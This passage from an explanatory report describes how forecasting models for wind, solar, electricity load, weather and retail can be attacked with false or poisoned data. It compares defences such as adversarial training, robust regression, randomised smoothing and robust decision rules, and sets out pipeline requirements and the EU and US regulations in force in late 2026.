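Heinrich and colleagues (2023) tested this on two kinds of model in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*. One predicted the output of a single wind farm, and the other used maps of wind speed to predict output for all of Germany. The attacker could change each wind speed by about 0.5 metres per second. According to the power curve of a common turbine, a change of that size should never alter output by more than 10 per cent of capacity.

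Tang (2021), in *Lasso Based Schemes for Solar Energy Forecasting*, tried adversarial training on a neural network that forecast sunlight at a solar plant in Zhejiang, China. The attacker could change each input by 1 per cent of its range.

The table shows the typical error before and after adversarial training. Wind errors are percentages of capacity, and solar errors are in watts per square metre. The last column gives the share of forecasts attackers would have to alter for adversarial training to reduce the average error overall.

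| Forecast | Error without an attack | Error under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power, all of Germany | 5.24 → 6.22 | 46.18 → 7.77 | 2.5% |
| Wind power, single farms | 12.90 → 13.24 | 15.30 → 14.99 | 52% |
| Sunlight, Zhejiang | 22.4 → 56.1 | 94.2 → 63.7 | 52% |

Adversarial training removed most of the attack's effect on the model for Germany, with a modest loss of accuracy. That model took in five maps of 8,500 wind speeds for each hour it forecast, so tiny changes could add up. Real turbines wouldn't react so strongly to such changes, so most of the damage must have come from quirks of the model. The single-farm model had far fewer inputs and was hard to attack even without adversarial training. To move its forecast a long way, the attacker had to make large changes to the wind speeds, and these looked physically consistent with the false forecast. Training can't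 make the model less sensitive to changes like these without making its forecasts worse.

Heinrich and colleagues suggest adding up forecasts for individual farms instead of using one model for the whole country. They didn't test whether that would be as accurate. Some targeted attacks on the German model still worked after adversarial training.

In the solar test, the trained model was almost as inaccurate on unaltered data as under attack. The break-even figure is rough because Tang measured the error on unaltered data over a year but the error under attack over one week in January. The attacker could also alter the month, day and hour, which any operator could check against a clock.

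If one forecast in 10,000 is altered, as the last section assumed, adversarial training would raise the average error in all three cases. The argument for it depends on rare attacks causing very large losses. If losses grow with the square of the error, for example, the share of forecasts that must be altered for adversarial training to break even falls from 2.5 to about 0.5 per cent for Germany.

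In newer work, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* reports that adversarial training improved accuracy on honest data for three of four datasets, and attributes this to less overfitting. On river flow, the error fell from 10.6 to 7.4 without an attack and from 12.1 to 10.1 with one. The model became more accurate but no harder to attack, since the attack added 2.7 to the error after adversarial training, up from 1.4 before. The paper doesn't compare this model with one that got the same amount of extra training on honest data, so the improvement may have little to do with the attacks used in training. On traffic, the only dataset where accuracy on honest data got worse, the error under attack fell by 5 per cent.

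Generating new attacks throughout training takes time. *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) generates them once, before training starts, using simple patterns such as scaling or ramping the inputs. That is faster, but it prepares the model for those patterns and not for an attacker who studies the finished model.

An easier precaution is to choose a model that is less vulnerable to attack. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient attacks usually disrupted larger pretrained models more easily than smaller ones, although TimesFM was an exception. An operator can also drop inputs that barely improve the forecast, which leaves attackers fewer inputs to alter.

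*MorphStrata* (2026) keeps several copies of a model, each with different randomly altered layers, so that an attacker doesn't know which copy will make the forecast. In most tests it resisted attacks about as well as an earlier method of this kind, and it needed little extra training. But a change to the input that distorts one copy's forecast may also distort the others', as with other copies trained on the same data.

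### Resisting false records

Robust regression limits how much any one record can affect the model, so it addresses poisoned training data, which adversarial training on altered inputs doesn't. Ordinary regression squares each error, so a record that is wrong by 500 MW counts as much as 25 records each wrong by 100 MW. A robust method makes the penalty for large errors grow more slowly or stop growing.

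Suppose demand was 1,000 MW on each of ten past days with the same weather, and an attacker changes two of the records to 1,500 MW. A model that predicts their average forecasts 1,100 MW, while one that predicts their median still forecasts 1,000 MW. If the attacker instead raises all ten records by 3 per cent, both models forecast 1,030 MW.

*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* tests robust regression on load records by raising or lowering the values in a randomly chosen share of them. These random changes are easier to resist than an attack that alters only the records for hot days.

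Defences against backdoors make training take longer. With *TimeGuard*, training a forecaster built on a seven-billion-parameter language model took about 19 hours, 1.43 times as long as ordinary training. An organisation that retrains once a month could easily accommodate the extra time.

### Smoothing and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing leaves the trained model alone. The operator adds random noise to the inputs, makes a forecast, repeats this many times and averages the results:

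g(x) = average of f(x + e), where e is random noise with standard deviation σ

If the model has a sharp quirk near the honest inputs, the noisy copies mostly miss it and the average barely shows it.

The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let t be the largest movement in the forecast that the operator will tolerate, and let C be the variance of the forecasts across the noisy copies. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, prove that the smoothed forecast can't move by more than t if the total size of the attacker's change is below

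R = σ × √ln(1 + t²/C)

The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the load forecast that gives each of 24 hourly temperatures a weight of 10 MW per degree, C is 24 × 10² = 2,400 when the noise is 1 degree. If the operator tolerates a movement of 100 MW, R is √ln(1 + 10,000/2,400), or about 1.28 degrees, which covers an attacker who shifts every temperature by up to 0.26 degrees.

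The attacker would actually have to shift every temperature by 0.42 degrees to move this forecast by 100 MW. Zhang and Frank get closer to this limit by also measuring the slope of the smoothed forecast. For a weighted sum, their improved formula gives exactly 0.42.

Smoothing doesn't change this forecast, however, because the noise cancels out when the operator averages the copies. Raising every temperature by one degree still adds 240 MW. Smoothing can flatten local irregularities, but it can't remove a linear dependence on temperature, whether real or learned.

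The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the original forecast was right, or whether a shift of less than 100 MW could change which power stations run. It depends on estimates from random samples, so it holds with high probability rather than certainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences, argues in its full title that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. Zhang and Frank tested their method on estimating the angle of rotated handwritten digits, not on forecasts.

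Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, tested smoothing on forecasts, including those for electricity and traffic. It usually reduced the error under moderate and large attacks but sometimes increased it slightly under small ones. Training the model on data with random noise added helped against attacks of every size and, unexpectedly, also tended to improve forecasts that weren't under attack. This training is a sensible defence to try first because it doesn't require generating attacks.

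Their guarantee covers a whole range of possible outcomes, but it limits only the average movement across all percentiles. A shop that orders stock at the 75th percentile would need a guarantee for that percentile.

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) extends smoothing to models that forecast many series at once. It also trains a forecaster against an attacker that can alter only a few of the series, which is closer to what someone could do after breaking into one supplier or a few meters.

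### Why global weather models are harder to protect

Adversarial training would take far more computation than ordinary training for a model like GenCast. Ordinary training uses one denoising pass per example, but one attack on a two-day forecast takes 50 rounds of eight passes, or 400 passes, even with the shortcut that Imgrund and colleagues devised. If ordinary training took a week, training against a fresh attack on every example would take nearly eight years on the same computers. Using weaker attacks, or adversarial training only at the end, would reduce the computation.

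There are also too many possible targets. A model that had learned to resist attacks on its wind forecasts for London might still be vulnerable to attacks on its rain forecasts for Dhaka. A weather model has to react to small differences in the starting grid because some of them grow into storms, so making it less sensitive could make it miss a storm.

For a given change per input, smoothing requires more noise as the number of inputs grows. If an attacker changes 10 million values by 0.07 of the typical background error, the total size of the change is 0.07 × √10,000,000, or about 221 background errors. If a weather service tolerates a forecast shift twice as large as the spread caused by the noise, the formula above requires noise of about 174 background errors on every value. For a temperature with a background error of 1 degree, the noise would be about 174 degrees, which would hide the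 actual weather.

Imgrund and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that no certifiably robust weather model existed. They advised against large-scale use of AI forecasts unless weather services could fully trust their data sources. ECMWF and NOAA now run AI models every day, so the practical protection is to keep physics-based models and human forecasters alongside them.

### Decisions that tolerate a wrong forecast

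A decision rule can allow for the possibility that the forecast is false. Robust optimisation replaces the single forecast with a range Y and picks the action a with the smallest worst-case cost:

minimise over a: maximum over y in Y of C(a, y)

The forecast's range needs a minimum width based on past errors. If the model alone sets the width, an attacker can make the decision look safe by narrowing the range.

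In the earlier stock example, this kind of protection adds little to the shop's expected cost but prevents only a small part of the possible harm. The forecast mean is 100 units and the best order is 113.5. Suppose an attacker may have shifted the forecast by up to 20 units, so the true mean could be anywhere from 80 to 120. The order with the smallest worst-case cost is then about 115.7 units. It adds only about 0.3 to the expected cost if the forecast is unaltered, and it lowers the worst case from 80 to 74. The expected cost with an unaltered forecast would be 51, so most of the possible harm remains.

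Power stations add capacity in large blocks, which makes protection more effective but also more expensive. In the earlier two-plant example, plant A can supply 600 MW and plant B needs a day's notice. With a 3 per cent reserve, the operator starts plant B when the forecast is above about 583 MW. To guard against a forecast that is 10 per cent too low, the operator would have to start plant B when the forecast is above 540 MW (600 × 0.9).

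On a day when the untampered forecast is between 540 and 583 MW, plant B isn't needed, and running it for four hours as a precaution adds €22,000 to the bill, including the cost of starting it. If one day in five falls in that band, the precaution costs 73 × €22,000, or about €1.6 million a year. The false forecast in the earlier example caused a loss of €1.6 million in a single day, so the extra reserve would pay for itself if it prevented roughly one such attack a year. It would also protect against ordinary forecast errors of the same size, which are probably more common than attacks.

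Starting plant B every day would cost up to €8 million a year. Most of the saving comes from starting it as a precaution only on days when a plausible forecast error could change the schedule. A plant that can start within minutes, or customers who agree to use less electricity at short notice, might provide the same protection for less money.

An operator can also limit how far one forecast may change an action. In the earlier supermarket example, false sales records cut an order from 35 units to 13. If the system can't cut an order by more than 20 per cent a day without approval, the first false order is 28 units and the attacker needs five days to reach 13, which gives staff time to notice. But the limit also slows the response to real changes. A shop needs to order far more water before a heat wave, and the US National Hurricane Center would have lost time if it had raised its forecast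 for Hurricane Melissa in small steps.

Aid that depends on a forecast threshold can be made less sensitive to small changes in the forecast if the payment rises gradually. Suppose a programme pays nothing when 40 per cent of an ensemble predicts a severe flood, the full amount at 60 per cent, and a proportional amount in between. Changing one member of a 51-member ensemble then shifts the payment by about a tenth of the full amount, instead of all of it as could happen with a single threshold.

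As a last resort, the operator can switch to a simpler forecast when the main one looks suspicious. For tomorrow's electricity demand, this fallback could be the demand on the same day last week. It will be less accurate, but altering today's weather data can't corrupt it. An attacker could set off alarms to force the operator onto the fallback, so the operator should know in advance how large its errors can get.

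Using a simpler model isn't enough protection by itself. Tang altered weather data to fool a neural network, then gave the same data to a simpler statistical model, whose typical error rose from 14 to 91 watts per square metre. That is a surprisingly large effect for 1 per cent changes to a handful of inputs, and it may partly reflect how that particular model was built. Still, a fallback that uses the same data as the main model can fail at the same time.

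### Minimum requirements for a pipeline

The following list is a judgement about the least an organisation should do before it lets a forecast drive decisions that could hurt people or cost a great deal. No single law or standard sets it out.

1. List every data source, who controls it and which decisions depend on it.
2. Authenticate every feed, and reject old messages that someone sends again.
3. Use at least two sources that don't share instruments or models, and cap the influence of each.
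4. Keep a protected copy of the historical data, and require a second person to approve changes to it.
5. Attack the whole pipeline in a test environment before using it and after each retraining, and score the results by decision loss.
6. Set a limit on how far an action can change without approval.
7. Keep a fallback that doesn't use the suspect data, and practise switching to it.
8. Name a person on each shift who can override the forecast.
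9. Keep logs that allow someone else to reconstruct each decision.

Scoring tests by decision loss matters because the attack that moves a forecast furthest doesn't always raise costs the most, as the mirror attack on factory schedules showed. Kortmann and Cramer argue that testers should design attacks around the scheduling problem. A useful test would replay a year of real days with and without an attack, and report the average extra cost and the cost on the worst few days.

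The person who can override the forecast needs to see its inputs, have a second forecast to compare it with and be free to act without waiting for a manager. Overrides can also do harm, as when staff at the Chinese supermarket chain ordered early, so the log should record who changed what and why.

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs the inputs as they arrived, any corrections, the version of the model, the forecast, the decision rule and the final action. For models that use random noise, such as GenCast, the investigator also needs the random numbers to reproduce the forecast. The organisation should keep these records in a log that people who can alter the data can't edit.

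*Detect, Repair and Audit* also argues for looking beyond the model. In its example, false readings from a local meter distort the forecast for a group of small generators. The generators then sell the wrong amount of power, and fixing the forecasting model wouldn't undo that sale.

### What is binding in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct rule on adversarial attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure, and it mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Other articles require automatic logs and human oversight, including the ability to override the system.

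High-risk systems under the Act include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, so a load forecast doesn't automatically qualify. A model that sets how much reserve a small island grid keeps might meet that test, while one that only helps a large grid save fuel probably wouldn't.

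The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

The EU's network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows has been in force since June 2024, with its detailed requirements taking effect in stages. It requires power companies whose failure could disrupt those flows to assess cyber risks, protect important systems, manage risks from suppliers and report attacks. The code covers the security of computer systems but doesn't set a test for how far false data can move a forecast.

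NERC, which oversees the security of the North American grid, sets mandatory reliability standards enforced with fines. One standard, CIP-012, requires operators to protect the real-time data that control centres send each other. It normally doesn't cover a commercial weather company's forecast for the next day, even though that forecast helps operators decide which plants will run. Other NERC standards cover suppliers, access to important systems and the quality of real-time data, but none requires operators to test their own load forecasts by attacking them.

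The remaining guidance is voluntary. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. It recommends testing, human oversight and a way to keep operating when the AI fails. NIST's taxonomy of attacks gives organisations a common vocabulary and names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (mathematical proof of how a model behaves) as the main defences against evasion. It also warns that the first two reduce accuracy and the third takes a great deal of computing.

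The AI Act's list of critical infrastructure doesn't include weather forecasting or public storm warnings, so a model can influence an evacuation without having to meet the robustness requirements that would apply to a safety component in a power grid. The World Meteorological Organization's data policy commits countries to share essential observations, but it doesn't require anyone to test forecasting models against false observations.

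Retail has even less specific regulation. Stock ordering isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act, even when the product is food or medicine. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers large food wholesalers and parts of the medicine supply chain, but it concerns their network security, not the quality of their forecasts.

Data buyers such as grid operators and retailers could close part of the gap themselves by requiring authentication, records of origin and prompt notice of security breaches in their contracts with suppliers. This would probably be faster than waiting for new laws, but a small weather service that depends on free data from abroad has no contract in which to set such terms.
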